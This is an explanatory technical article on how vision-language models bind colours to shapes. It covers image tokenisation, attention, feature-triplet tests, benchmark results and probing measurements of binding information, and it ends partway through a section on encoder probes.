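# Which object's attributes a vision-language model retrieves when it describes a scene

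## Image tokens, text tokens and the binding problem

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text as input and produces text. VLMs caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. In most VLMs whose internals researchers study, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, a small connecting network converts those vectors into the format a language model uses for words, and the language model then continues the text.

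Binding means keeping track of which features belong to which object in a particular scene. Recognising colours and shapes is not enough to distinguish a picture of a red square and a blue circle from one of a blue square and a red circle, because both contain the same colours and shapes. A binding error is a report that gives an object a feature belonging to another object, such as "a blue square" for the first picture. One way to test binding is to give the model the first picture with the text "This image contains a red square and a", which it should continue with "blue circle". The circle is then the target object, the one whose features the model should report next.

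### From pixels to image tokens

Suppose LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM used in many experiments, is given a picture 336 pixels on each side, with the square on the left and the circle on the right. Its image encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026), where 14 is the side of a patch in pixels. The encoder divides the picture into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, the same number that *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives for a 336-pixel view.

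Each patch becomes a vector, and the encoder's layers then mix information between patches. A patch from the middle of the red square is plain red, so its 196 pixels don't show whether the shape is a square or a circle. Its vector can encode "square" only if the encoder brings in information from the patches along the edges. Some binding therefore has to happen before the language model receives the vectors.

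A projector converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. The original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), multiplies the encoder's output Z by a trained matrix W to get H = WZ, a series of vectors, each the same length as the language model's word vectors. Each vector in H is an image token. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes the result as a sequence of "visual words" and notes that the projector can also be a small multi-layer network. A separate step splits the prompt into text tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own learned vector. The language model receives the 576 image tokens followed by the text tokens as one sequence.

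The red square is spread across many vectors in that sequence, and no single one represents it. If the square is 84 pixels wide and lines up with the grid, it covers 6 × 6 = 36 patches. *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) lists this spread over many tokens as one difference between binding in VLMs and the symbol-like mechanisms found earlier in text-only models.

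The Qwen models, the other family that recurs in this research, work slightly differently. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one image token. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists a patch side of 16 pixels for the 2-billion-parameter version, so one token covers 32 × 32 pixels. The same square would fall on nine to sixteen tokens, depending on its position on the grid. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of its encoder and adds them to the language model's activations at its first three layers, a technique called DeepStack. *ReLoop-UME* places these additions at decoder layers 5, 11 and 17, but the developers' own description is more likely to be right. Because some visual information enters at these later points, an experimenter who alters Qwen3-VL's image tokens only at the input leaves that information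 unchanged.

### What happens inside the language model

A language model of this kind is a transformer, a stack of layers that all work on the same set of vectors, one per token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each token's vector as a "residual stream", a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it:

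x(final) = x(start) + the sum of all the layers' outputs

Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. The intermediate vectors are called activations. Because each component only adds its output to a running sum, an experimenter can remove or replace one component's contribution and leave the others unchanged, at least within that layer.

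An attention head works in four steps. Here xᵢ is the residual stream at token i, and j ranges over token i and every earlier token.

1. The head computes a query for token i, and a key and a value for every token j: qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.
2. It scores each pair by the dot product of query and key, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one: Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where d is the length of the query.
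3. It averages the values with those weights: rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
4. It multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product, W_O rᵢ, to the residual stream of token i.

Elhage and colleagues stress that the attention weights A determine where a head's information comes from, while W_V and W_O determine what the head copies. The two are separable, so a head could select the circle's tokens by their location and copy their colour. According to *ReLoop-UME*, the small 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL has 28 layers with 12 heads each, or 336 heads to search.

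Information flows only forward along the sequence, so image tokens cannot draw on text that comes after them. When the image comes first, its tokens have the same activations whatever the prompt mentions. The model can therefore only choose the target object at the text tokens, which can draw on the image tokens before them.

The model chooses the next word using only the final residual stream of the last token, here the word "a". It multiplies this vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score (a logit) for every word or word piece in the vocabulary. The 576 image tokens and the earlier words influence the choice only through what attention heads have copied from them. For the model to answer "blue", something that favours "blue" therefore has to be in the last token's vector by the top layer.

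The four steps don't account for token order or position, so models add position encodings. Current language models usually use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. If R_m is the rotation for position m, then (R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k), so the score depends on the distance between two tokens, not on their absolute positions. LLaVA-1.5's language model numbers image tokens row by row in a single sequence, so a patch comes 24 positions after the one directly above it. The Qwen models instead give each image token separate coordinates for time, height and width, a scheme called MRoPE. Qwen3-VL interleaves the three coordinates across the vector's dimensions, because giving each its own block of dimensions, as before, led to unequal frequency ranges.

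The image encoder has its own position encodings. In Qwen3-VL, these include position vectors that the encoder adds to the patches, so an image token's contents can include its position in the picture. RoPE in the language model, by contrast, changes the attention weights but not the values. For a text token to hold a record of where an object is, as in the "position IDs" that Assouel and colleagues report, that record must be part of the vectors' contents, either supplied by the encoder or computed by earlier layers.

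Qwen3.5, a newer model, still inserts image tokens into the text sequence, but *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5's language model as having three linear attention layers for every ordinary attention layer. Linear attention compresses earlier tokens into a running state instead of computing a separate softmax weight for each one. Methods that read or edit those weights therefore apply directly to only a quarter of Qwen3.5's layers, and most findings about attention heads come from older models.

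### Two scenes with the same features

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem using two codes for a scene. The feature code is a list of ones and zeros that records which features are present. A scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same feature code as one with a blue square and a red circle, because the entries for red, blue, square and circle are all 1 in both. The object code has one entry for each possible object. In the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, the first scene's object code is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the second's is 0, 1, 1, 0. The object code determines the feature code, but not the other way round.

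How much information the feature code leaves out depends on which scenes are possible. If every scene contains two objects that differ in both colour and shape, and both pairings of colour with shape are equally likely, the feature code leaves exactly one bit undecided. If a scene may contain any combination of the four objects, seven scenes fit the same list of features. Huang and colleagues define the binding information in a representation Z as I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z), the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about the object code O. They also define a stricter version that subtracts what the features alone would explain.

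The same loss occurs when a network represents a scene by adding up vectors for its features, since red + square + blue + circle is the same sum for both pictures. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) gives the older name for this, the "superposition catastrophe", in which activating the codes for a, b and c together loses the information that a was paired with b and b with c.

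A VLM avoids this problem in its image tokens, which keep the two objects in different vectors. But the problem comes back at the last token if a head there splits its attention equally between a token from the square and one from the circle. If the values are plain sums of feature vectors, the head returns ½(red + square) + ½(blue + circle) for the first picture and ½(blue + square) + ½(red + circle) for the second, which are the same vector. A head with all its weight on the circle returns blue + circle for the first picture and red + circle for the second, so the ambiguity disappears. On this simplified account, the model gets the colour right if its attention is selective enough, which requires a query that matches the circle's tokens and not the square's. That query could use the circle's location, but not its colour, which the model has yet to retrieve.

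### Compositional and conjunctive codes

All of this assumes that the model uses the same vector for "red" in every red object. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) calls this a compositional code and contrasts it with a conjunctive code, which has a separate representation for each combination, such as one for red squares and another for red circles. With eight colours and eight shapes, a compositional code needs 16 vectors and a conjunctive code needs 64. Adding size, texture and material widens the gap quickly.

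A compositional code is more economical than a purely conjunctive one, but its larger advantage is that it generalises. Whatever a network with a compositional code learns about red triangles carries over to other red objects, and it can represent a purple hexagon without having encountered one. A purely conjunctive code would have to learn each combination from scratch. Frankland, Webb and Cohen argue in *No Coincidence, George* that this flexibility inevitably limits a system to handling a few items at once. In their account of human cognition, a stable vocabulary of features, learned slowly, combines with fast temporary links that record what currently goes with what. Items held at the same time interfere with one another because they share the same vocabulary.

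Location helps to keep objects apart, but their codes can still overlap. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) uses the example of a blue object in the upper left and another in the lower right. Each code combines "blue" with a place, so the two codes share their "blue" part and can interfere. Conjunctive codes would not overlap in this way. Campbell and colleagues therefore conclude that if VLMs make binding errors, they must have compositional codes. The inference is reasonable but indirect. They worked mainly with proprietary models whose activations they could not inspect, and a wrong colour can have more ordinary causes, such as poor resolution.

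In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B images with one coloured shape at a random position and measured how similar the object's vectors were for every pair of colour-shape combinations. They then used representational similarity analysis, which compares the model's table of similarities with the table that a hypothesis predicts. Under a compositional code, a red square should be fairly similar to a red circle and to a blue square. Under a conjunctive code, it should be no closer to them than to a blue circle. The model's table correlated at 0.93 with the compositional prediction and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The second figure is presumably this high because both predictions make each object most similar to itself. The result is good evidence that shared feature codes dominate, though it doesn't rule out a smaller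 conjunctive part. They also found that in crowded scenes the model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the object it had to find, which is the sort of interference the theory predicts.

### Borrowed terms from the study of human vision

Much of the vocabulary comes from psychology. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that people register simple features such as colour and orientation automatically and across the whole visual field at once, but must focus attention on one location after another to combine those features into objects. In their first experiment, six people searched for a green T among green Xs and brown Ts on cards with up to 30 letters. Each extra letter added about 60 milliseconds to the search time. When the target was instead any blue letter or any S, so that a single feature was enough to identify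 it, each extra letter added about 3 milliseconds on cards that contained a target.

If attention combines features, overloading it should produce wrong combinations. Treisman's *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* describes an experiment in which people saw a display for about a fifth of a second and had to report two digits first, then any coloured letters they had noticed. On about a third of trials, they reported the colour of one letter with the shape of another, almost as often as they reported a correct pair. These illusory conjunctions are the human counterpart of binding errors. To explain them, Treisman proposed that each kind of feature has its own map, connected to a master map of locations, and that attending to a place on the master map retrieves the features there.

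The theory is less strict than this outline suggests. Treisman acknowledged that people search for some combinations much faster than 60 milliseconds per item when the features are easy to tell apart. Treisman and Gelade also allowed that expectations influence what people see, so even without attention, nobody is likely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. Coloured geometric shapes are useful test material partly because a square, unlike the sun, has no usual colour to guess.

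"Attention" also means different things in psychology and machine learning. In Treisman's theory, attention selects one region at a time. A transformer has many attention heads working in parallel, each spreading its weights over all the available tokens, and nothing in the architecture forces any head to concentrate on a single object.

The other borrowed idea is the visual index. In *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, Pylyshyn (2001) argued that people can pick out four or five objects without first encoding any of their properties, much as the words "this" and "that" refer to a thing without describing it. Assouel and colleagues cite the theory as a precedent for position IDs. Visual indexes also resemble "binding IDs", content-free markers that text-only language models add to an entity and its attribute. They match position IDs only loosely, because in Pylyshyn's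 *Some Assumptions of the Visual Indexing Theory (FINST Theory)* an index stays with its object while the object moves and changes its appearance, so it cannot encode a location.

### Tools for looking inside a model

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the scene, such as the target's colour, from a model's activations. Huang and colleagues prove that a probe's average error (its cross-entropy loss) can never fall below H(O | Z), the true uncertainty about the property given the activations. A low loss on new scenes therefore shows that the activations contain the information, while a high loss may only mean that the probe was too simple to extract it. Neither result shows that the model uses the information, because probes, like representational similarity analysis, provide only correlational evidence.

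The remaining tools intervene on the model, so they provide causal evidence. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another to see how the output changes. If the first picture had a green circle and the second a blue one, and the patched model answers "green", then the copied activations carried the colour and later layers used it. Patching can only reveal what differs between the two inputs, so the findings depend heavily on which pair the researcher chooses.

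Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. A drop in accuracy is evidence that the model relies on the component for the task, but it does not show what the component contributes. If accuracy does not drop, other components may have compensated for the loss.

Steering pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, for example by adding a vector, to produce a particular output. Success shows that the direction can control the answer. It is weaker evidence about what the model does without steering, because a strong push can produce activations that no real image would.

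## Scene description prompts as tests of behaviour

A behavioural test uses only a model's answers, so researchers can run one on proprietary models as well as open ones. They usually start with behavioural tests because they need to find an error that occurs reliably before they can look for its cause inside the model. What a test can show depends on the wording of the prompt and on how many features the objects in the image share.

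### Four ways to ask about one scene

Suppose an image contains a red square on the left, a blue circle in the middle and a green triangle on the right.

The most demanding prompt is a request for a full description. Campbell and colleagues told models to answer only with a JSON array, a structured list with one entry per object that gives its shape and colour. Their prompt listed 15 possible shapes and 15 possible colours. The model has to find every object, keep each colour with its shape and keep track of what it has already listed, so a wrong list could reflect a failure at any of these steps. The prompt's example sentence mentions two green scissors and one orange arrow, but its sample JSON lists one green scissors and two orange arrows. This error was in every trial, so it can't explain why some scenes were harder than others, though it may have lowered accuracy across all of them.

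The missing-object task is narrower. The two-object prompt in the previous section was one example. With three objects, the text might read "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". The model then has to match the two descriptions to two objects, work out which object remains and name it. Assouel and colleagues used this task for most of their experiments on model internals. It suits those experiments because the answer is short and begins at a known token.

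A direct colour question removes the elimination step. Assouel and colleagues asked for the colour of a named shape and told the model to reply with only a colour. The word "triangle" identifies the target, so the model only has to retrieve its colour. This works only if a single object in the scene has that shape, because with two triangles the question has two correct answers.

A relational question identifies the target through another object, for example by asking for the colour of the object directly left of the green triangle. The model has to find the triangle, then the object to its left, then that object's colour. Only two of the seven models that Assouel and colleagues tested were at ceiling on questions like this. A wrong answer may come from misreading the relation rather than from a binding error. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*,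 Chodavarapu (2026) asked three fairly recent open models three-option spatial questions about photographs. They got 40–51% right, where guessing would give 33%.

In another experiment, Campbell and colleagues showed models six objects in three pairs. They asked either for every object's colour and shape, in a JSON form with a labelled slot for each object, or for one feature of one object. GPT-4o scored 97% on the full form and 86% on the single question, and Gemini Ultra 1.5 scored 100% and 81%. GPT-4v did better on the single question, scoring 95% against 85% on the form. The scores are not strictly comparable, since one answer contains twelve features and the other contains one. Still, a model that fails a question about one object may be able to describe that object correctly as part of a list.

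### Feature triplets and the 2024 experiments

Campbell and colleagues designed their full-description test around feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different feature. In their example, {green X, green triangle, yellow triangle}, the first two objects are green and the last two are triangles. A model that registers all the features but loses track of which object each one belongs to may report a yellow X, which the image does not contain.

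The flat (2D) scenes contained 10 to 15 objects and the rendered 3D scenes 8 to 12. The experimenters varied the range of colours and shapes so that some scenes had many triplets and others few. They dropped any triplet count with fewer than 20 trials. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and scored each model's description by its edit distance from the correct one. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) defines this distance as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one description into the other.

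Errors rose with the number of triplets in both kinds of scene, and also with the number of objects. When people checked pictures from four text-to-image models (Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, Parti and Muse) against the prompts, errors again rose with the number of triplets, so the effect isn't limited to models that take images as input.

A red square and a blue circle are enough to produce a false "red circle" without a triplet, and scenes full of distinct objects contain many such pairs. A triplet adds an object that neither of its features alone can identify. In the example, "green" fits both the X and the green triangle, and "triangle" fits both triangles. If a model uses one feature of an object to look up the other, the lookup is ambiguous for the green triangle.

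Edit distance is an imprecise test of this idea because it doesn't separate a false yellow X from an omitted object or a misnamed shade. Scenes with many triplets tend to have few colours and shapes, so they are also likely to contain identical objects, and a model that loses count of those will leave some out. The triplet count also treats two shades as either the same or different, although the palette included similar shades such as red, salmon and magenta, and green, lime and olive. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that the similarity between a model's internal feature vectors accounts for error patterns in visual search, so lime and green may interfere almost as much as two greens. The triplet result is good evidence that overlapping features cause errors, but weaker evidence that the additional errors are false combinations.

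Campbell and colleagues' visual search experiment shows more clearly that the number of objects is not the whole explanation. Each image had 4 to 50 distractors, and half the images also contained a target. In the easy 2D condition, the target was a green circle among red circles, and all four models were perfect at every number of distractors. In the hard condition, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as more objects were added. Both conditions had the same numbers of objects, but the distractors in the hard one supply both features of a green L, so a model that mixes up features can report a target that isn't there. This can't happen in the easy condition, because an image without the target contains nothing green.

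The counting experiment used 1 to 20 objects and varied feature entropy (how varied the colours and shapes in a scene are). Accuracy was very high up to about five objects and fell sharply from six. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all the objects were identical. This again shows that the number of objects isn't enough to predict performance. But the errors on identical objects can't be binding errors in the strict sense, because swapping features between identical green circles leaves the scene unchanged. The model must be failing to keep the objects themselves apart.

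GPT-4v's score on the full JSON form also rose, from 85% to 100%, when Campbell and colleagues gave it the three pairs as separate images. Splitting the scene this way leaves fewer objects to interfere with one another in each image, but it may also give each object more image tokens.

The models' failures have been compared to the mistakes people make when they have to respond quickly. The comparison is somewhat loose, because the search and counting prompts included instructions to describe each object before giving a final answer. The models still failed, even though this gave them some room to go through the scene in steps.

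### Two colours crossed with two shapes

The smallest scene with maximum overlap contains a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. There are four ways to choose three of these objects, and all four are feature triplets:

| Three objects | Shared colour | Shared shape | False combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square, red circle, blue square | red | square | blue circle |
| red square, red circle, blue circle | red | circle | blue square |
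| red square, blue square, blue circle | blue | square | red circle |
| red circle, blue square, blue circle | blue | circle | red square |

The last column lists the objects that a model might wrongly assemble from each set of three, and all of these objects are in the scene. For example, the correct completion of "This image contains a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a" is "blue circle", and any other combination of the scene's colours and shapes repeats an object from the prompt. A model that combines the blue circle's colour with a neighbouring object's shape answers "blue square", but the same answer could also come from a model that chose the wrong object and described it correctly.

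The same holds for larger grids. With C colours, S shapes and one object for each combination, there are C × S × (C − 1) × (S − 1) triplets, because the middle object can be any of the C × S objects, S − 1 others share its colour, and C − 1 others share its shape. This gives 4 triplets for the small scene and 36 for three colours and three shapes, out of 84 possible sets of three objects.

Assouel and colleagues used these complete grids as their low-entropy scenes, whose objects share few colours and shapes. Their high-entropy scenes have mostly distinct ones. A four-object high-entropy scene drew the most distinct combinations from four colours and four shapes, and a nine-object scene gave each object its own colour and shape. If no two objects share a feature, the scene has no triplets. Accuracy on the missing-object task differed greatly between the two kinds:

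| Model | High-entropy scenes | Low-entropy scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% |

The gap ranges from 22 to 43 percentage points on the same task and grid layouts. It supports the 2024 finding about overlapping features, using a simpler score than edit distance. A larger model isn't always better at this, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 7-billion one by almost 18 points on low-entropy scenes.

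### Ruling out guesses and habits

Another weakness of the complete grid is that a reader can guess the last object without looking at the picture. After "a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a", only "blue circle" completes the pattern. The same is true of the nine-object grid once the prompt has named eight objects. The last object is harder to guess from a high-entropy prompt, since knowing three different colours is little help in guessing the fourth unless the reader knows the full palette. Guessing should therefore help on low-entropy scenes, where the models did worse. Either the models made little use of the pattern, or the true gap between low- and high-entropy scenes is larger than the table shows.

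An obvious check for guessing is to run the same prompts without the image, or with a plain grey one. Chodavarapu did this with six open models, using multiple-choice questions about photographs. On 500 questions about how two things in a photo relate, such as a man and his trousers, the models scored 66–95% with a grey image. Under one wording of the prompt, every model did better without the picture than with it. Questions about colour depended more on the image, which added 18 to 39 points for three of the models, but one of those three still scored 54–56% without it, compared with 33% by chance. Coloured shapes have no usual colour to guess, but a model can still guess from the list in the missing-object prompt.

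A stricter control keeps the text fixed and changes only the image. The prompt "This image contains a red square and a" can accompany an image of a red square and a blue circle, or one of a red square and a green circle. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it can't score above 50%. The direct question "What colour is the square?" allows an even closer match between images. The answer is "red" for a red square and a blue circle, and "blue" for a blue square and a red circle, although both images contain the same two colours and two shapes. The missing-object task can't use that pair with a single prompt, because the prompt has to name an object that is present and the two images have no object in common.

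Even the article at the end of a prompt can be a clue to the answer. One of Assouel and colleagues' image sets included an orange cross as a possible target, but a prompt that ends in "a" rules out "orange", which needs "an".

Tests need a separate control for position, because a model might tend to name whatever is on the right or last in reading order. Swapping the objects' positions while keeping the prompt the same shows whether this is happening, since only the location of the correct answer changes. Assouel and colleagues put every object in every grid position and shuffled the others around it, so a preference for one corner could not produce high accuracy overall.

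The order of mention matters for a similar reason. If prompts always list objects from left to right and leave out the last, a model can succeed by naming the next object to the right, without checking which ones the text has mentioned. To prevent this, experimenters can shuffle the list and vary which object is missing. For the same image, a model should give the same answer to "A blue circle, a red square and a" as to "A red square, a blue circle and a".

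High-entropy scenes also serve as a control, testing whether the model can recognise the shapes, name the colours and follow the instruction when features hardly overlap. LLaVA-1.5-7B fails about 30% of the time even on these scenes, so overlap can't explain all its errors on low-entropy scenes.

### Sorting the wrong answers

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but the content of a mistake is also informative. For the earlier scene with the red square, blue circle and green triangle, the correct completion of "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a" is "green triangle".

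| Wrong answer | Type | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "blue circle" | repeated object | The model chose an object that the prompt had already named, then fetched its features correctly. |
| "blue triangle" | recombined features | The colour came from one object and the shape from another, perhaps because attention was split between them. |
| "purple triangle" | absent feature | The model misperceived the colour or guessed it. |

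The three types are easy to tell apart here because no two objects share a feature. In the complete grid of red and blue squares and circles, the first two types can't be distinguished. The scenes that cause the most binding errors therefore also make those errors hard to identify.

An incomplete grid is a useful compromise. If the image contains only Campbell and colleagues' three objects and the prompt is "This image contains a green X, a green triangle and a", the answer "yellow X" is clearly a recombination, because the image contains no such object. "Green X" is a repetition that shares neither colour nor shape with the target, the yellow triangle. "Green triangle" is ambiguous, because it could be a repetition or the target's shape with a neighbour's colour.

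A random mistake can also look like a binding error. Suppose a model chooses among ten colours to describe one of three objects, each a different colour. Two of the nine wrong colours belong to the other objects, so about 22% of purely random mistakes would look like binding errors. Any study that counts transferred features needs a baseline for these chance matches.

Multiple-choice tests can make errors easy to classify by assigning each type of error its own option. Chodavarapu's colour questions offer the right colour, the colour of another object in the photo, and an unrelated colour. However, a model that would otherwise have given a different answer has to pick one of the three.

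### Attribute binding in newer models

The most direct recent test of binding, *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), uses 524 photographs with groups of three to six objects of the same class, such as cars or umbrellas, and 9,580 questions about them. Some questions give a position and ask for a colour, or the reverse. Others identify an object by its neighbour ("the car to the right of the red car") or ask the model to confirm or reject a statement. A wrong answer counts as misbinding if it matches another object in the group, and as an out-of-set answer if it matches none of them.

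| Model | Correct | Misbinding, share of all questions | Misbinding, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 50.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 29.2% |

Misbinding is much rarer in the stronger models but still occurs. The absolute rates are probably somewhat inflated, because when the question asks for a position, almost any wrong answer is the position of another object in the group. The error then counts as misbinding, whatever caused it.

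Xu and colleagues also found that 77–85% of misbindings came from an object next to the target, which they take as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. Most of their groups have only three members, however, and a model that picked another object in the group at random would pick a neighbour 2/n of the time in groups of n, or two times in three in groups of three. Over the whole collection, with one question per object, that comes to about 60%. Questions that identify the target by its neighbour push the figure up further, because a model that just repeats the colour in the question names an adjacent object. Some effect of adjacency probably remains, but it is smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

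Results on visual search have changed more. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50% and o4-mini 54%, which is chance, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 98%. GPT-4o was also in the 2024 study, so its earlier result replicates, but the difficulty no longer shows in the newer models' accuracy. It still shows in GPT-5.5's effort, because the model used about five more reasoning tokens (text it writes before answering) for each additional letter when the target was present, but no more in the easy condition, where a unique colour marked the target. Claude Opus 4.8 typically used only about five tokens in total, so this measure shows little about it. Each condition had just 50 images at a given size, and 32 letters is fewer than the 50 distractors in Campbell and colleagues'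 largest scenes.

Small models without reasoning still perform much like the 2024 models. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) compared 1,250 people with two Gemini Flash-Lite models and Gemma 3 on images with 4 to 256 objects. The people and models had to say whether a solid yellow square (or cube) was present. When only the target was yellow, the models' error rates stayed below 5% regardless of the number of objects. When finding the target required a combination of features, error rates reached 40–50% in the most varied scenes.

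In one of those conditions, a larger version of the two-by-two grid, the target is a yellow square among yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles. People found this easier than the version without blue circles, probably because they could ignore the blue objects and had fewer yellow ones to check. The models found it harder, and they mostly erred by reporting a yellow square that wasn't there. False combinations would produce this error, since a yellow circle, a blue circle and a blue square form a triplet whose false combination is a yellow square.

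But a habit of answering "present" would look the same, and Zhang and colleagues have evidence that models can favour one answer. In the 3D scenes where the target differed from the distractors only in its combination of colour, shape and texture, the models missed up to 79% of targets but were almost perfect when there was no target. Izadi and colleagues describe a similar tendency in weaker models to answer "false". They therefore score search with the harmonic mean of accuracy on images with and without the target, which is zero if a model fails completely on either half. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.00 on their 2D images at every size from 20 to 50 objects. GPT-4o scored 0.71 with 20 objects and 0.25 with 40. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) also found that GPT-4o got worse at finding a combination of features as distractors increased, though the correlations were modest, at about −0.25.

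In *CountVideoBench* (2026), which shows one class of object per video, Gemini-3.1-pro counts accurately below about 10 objects and poorly beyond 28. That is a higher limit than the five or so objects of 2024, although video and still images aren't directly comparable. The benchmark also shows that a model's response habits can be mistaken for counting ability. LLaVA-Video-7B counted 30 objects correctly in 30–56% of cases, depending on the object's colour or shape, but never counted 28, 29, 31 or 32 correctly, evidently because it tends to answer 30.

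Results have not consistently supported Campbell and colleagues' prediction that varied features make counting easier. In the *Counting Circuits* baselines, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 76% on dots but 54% on more varied shapes and layouts, while LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 24% to 33%. The layouts changed along with the shapes, so these results don't isolate the effect of feature entropy.

The 2024 accuracy figures are therefore out of date for the strongest models. The basic contrast between single features and combinations still appears in smaller models, and in GPT-5.5 it appears in the amount of reasoning the model uses. None of these newer studies varied the number of feature triplets in a full description, so it is still unknown whether the strongest current models make more errors as the number of triplets increases.

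### One wrong answer, several causes

A model shown the red square, blue circle and green triangle might continue the prompt "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a" with "blue". This error may be a failure of perception, in which the triangle's image tokens never clearly encoded green. The model may instead have mistakenly selected the circle and retrieved its colour correctly. Or it may have selected the triangle but retrieved the colour from the circle's tokens.

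Further behavioural tests can make some of these explanations less likely. Wick blurred the crowded letter displays until each letter was a smear a few pixels wide, and both frontier models still found the target, so fine detail was not what limited them. Xu and colleagues cropped photographs to the target object plus a narrow margin and adapted the questions where they could. On those questions, LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate fell from 34% to 15%, which suggests that competition from other objects caused many of its errors. The remaining errors may be ordinary colour mistakes that happened to match a neighbour, or may have been caused by neighbours still partly visible at the edges. Gemini-3.5-Flash's rate went from 7% to 9%, so competition is a less convincing explanation for its errors, although cropping also removes context and changes the scale.

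Comparing prompts on the same image also helps distinguish selection errors from retrieval failures. If the model outputs "blue" in the missing-object task but "green" when asked for the triangle's colour, the image tokens must have contained the right colour. This suggests that the model selected the wrong object in the missing-object task, because only the direct question names the target. But the two prompts may lead the model to retrieve the colour in different ways, so a retrieval failure in the missing-object task remains possible.

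The second word of the answer does not reliably distinguish wrong selection ("blue circle") from wrong retrieval ("blue triangle"). By the time the model chooses the shape, "blue" is part of its input, so it can look for a blue object in the image, find the circle and answer "blue circle", even if it originally selected the triangle.

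## Reading position and feature information from activations

Activations can help distinguish the possible causes of a wrong answer, such as "blue" for a green triangle in an image that also contains a blue circle. If a probe can decode "green triangle" from the image tokens, the error probably occurs after the encoder. If the last token's vector encodes the circle's location just before the answer, the model probably selected the wrong object. This evidence is only correlational, but researchers can collect it at every layer and token.

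### How much binding information the encoder keeps

Huang and colleagues measured binding information, I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z), in DINOv2-Large, an image encoder trained on images without captions. O is the object code, which lists the objects present, and Z is the part of the encoder's output that the probe reads.

H(O) depends only on how many scenes are possible. With eight colours and eight shapes there are 64 possible objects. For each image, Huang and colleagues picked six colours and six shapes, then placed 18 of the 36 objects that these allow, making sure that every chosen colour and shape appeared. On average, three objects share each colour and three share each shape. There are 784 ways to pick the colours and shapes, and the test images use 131 that never occur in the training images. Each of the 131 allows 8,058,525,440 different sets of 18 objects. All of these scenes are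 equally likely, so

H(O) = log₂(131 × 8,058,525,440) ≈ 39.9 bits.

About 7.0 of those bits are uncertainty about which features are present (the feature code F). The other 32.9 are uncertainty about how the features combine.

To estimate H(O | Z), Huang and colleagues trained probes that each predict whether a particular object is in the picture, given Z and the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list. The probes' losses add up to a loss for the whole object code, which can't be less than H(O | Z). Subtracting this total from 39.9 therefore gives a lower bound on the binding information, though better probes might raise that bound.

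They did this for the encoder's summary token, a single vector that stands for the whole image, and for the full set of spatial tokens, one vector per patch.

| What the probe reads | Type of probe | Test loss (bits) | Binding information (bits) | Share of H(O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | linear | 34.2 | 5.7 | 14.3% |
| Summary token | quadratic | 22.0 | 17.9 | 44.9% |
| Summary token | four-layer network | 20.6 | 19.4 | 48.5% |
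| All spatial tokens | attention, then quadratic | 3.1 | 36.8 | 92.2% |

The probe for the spatial tokens works much like a simple attention head with a separate learned query for each possible object. It takes a weighted average of the tokens and applies a quadratic function to the result. When the object was in the picture, the largest weight almost always fell on the object's own patch.

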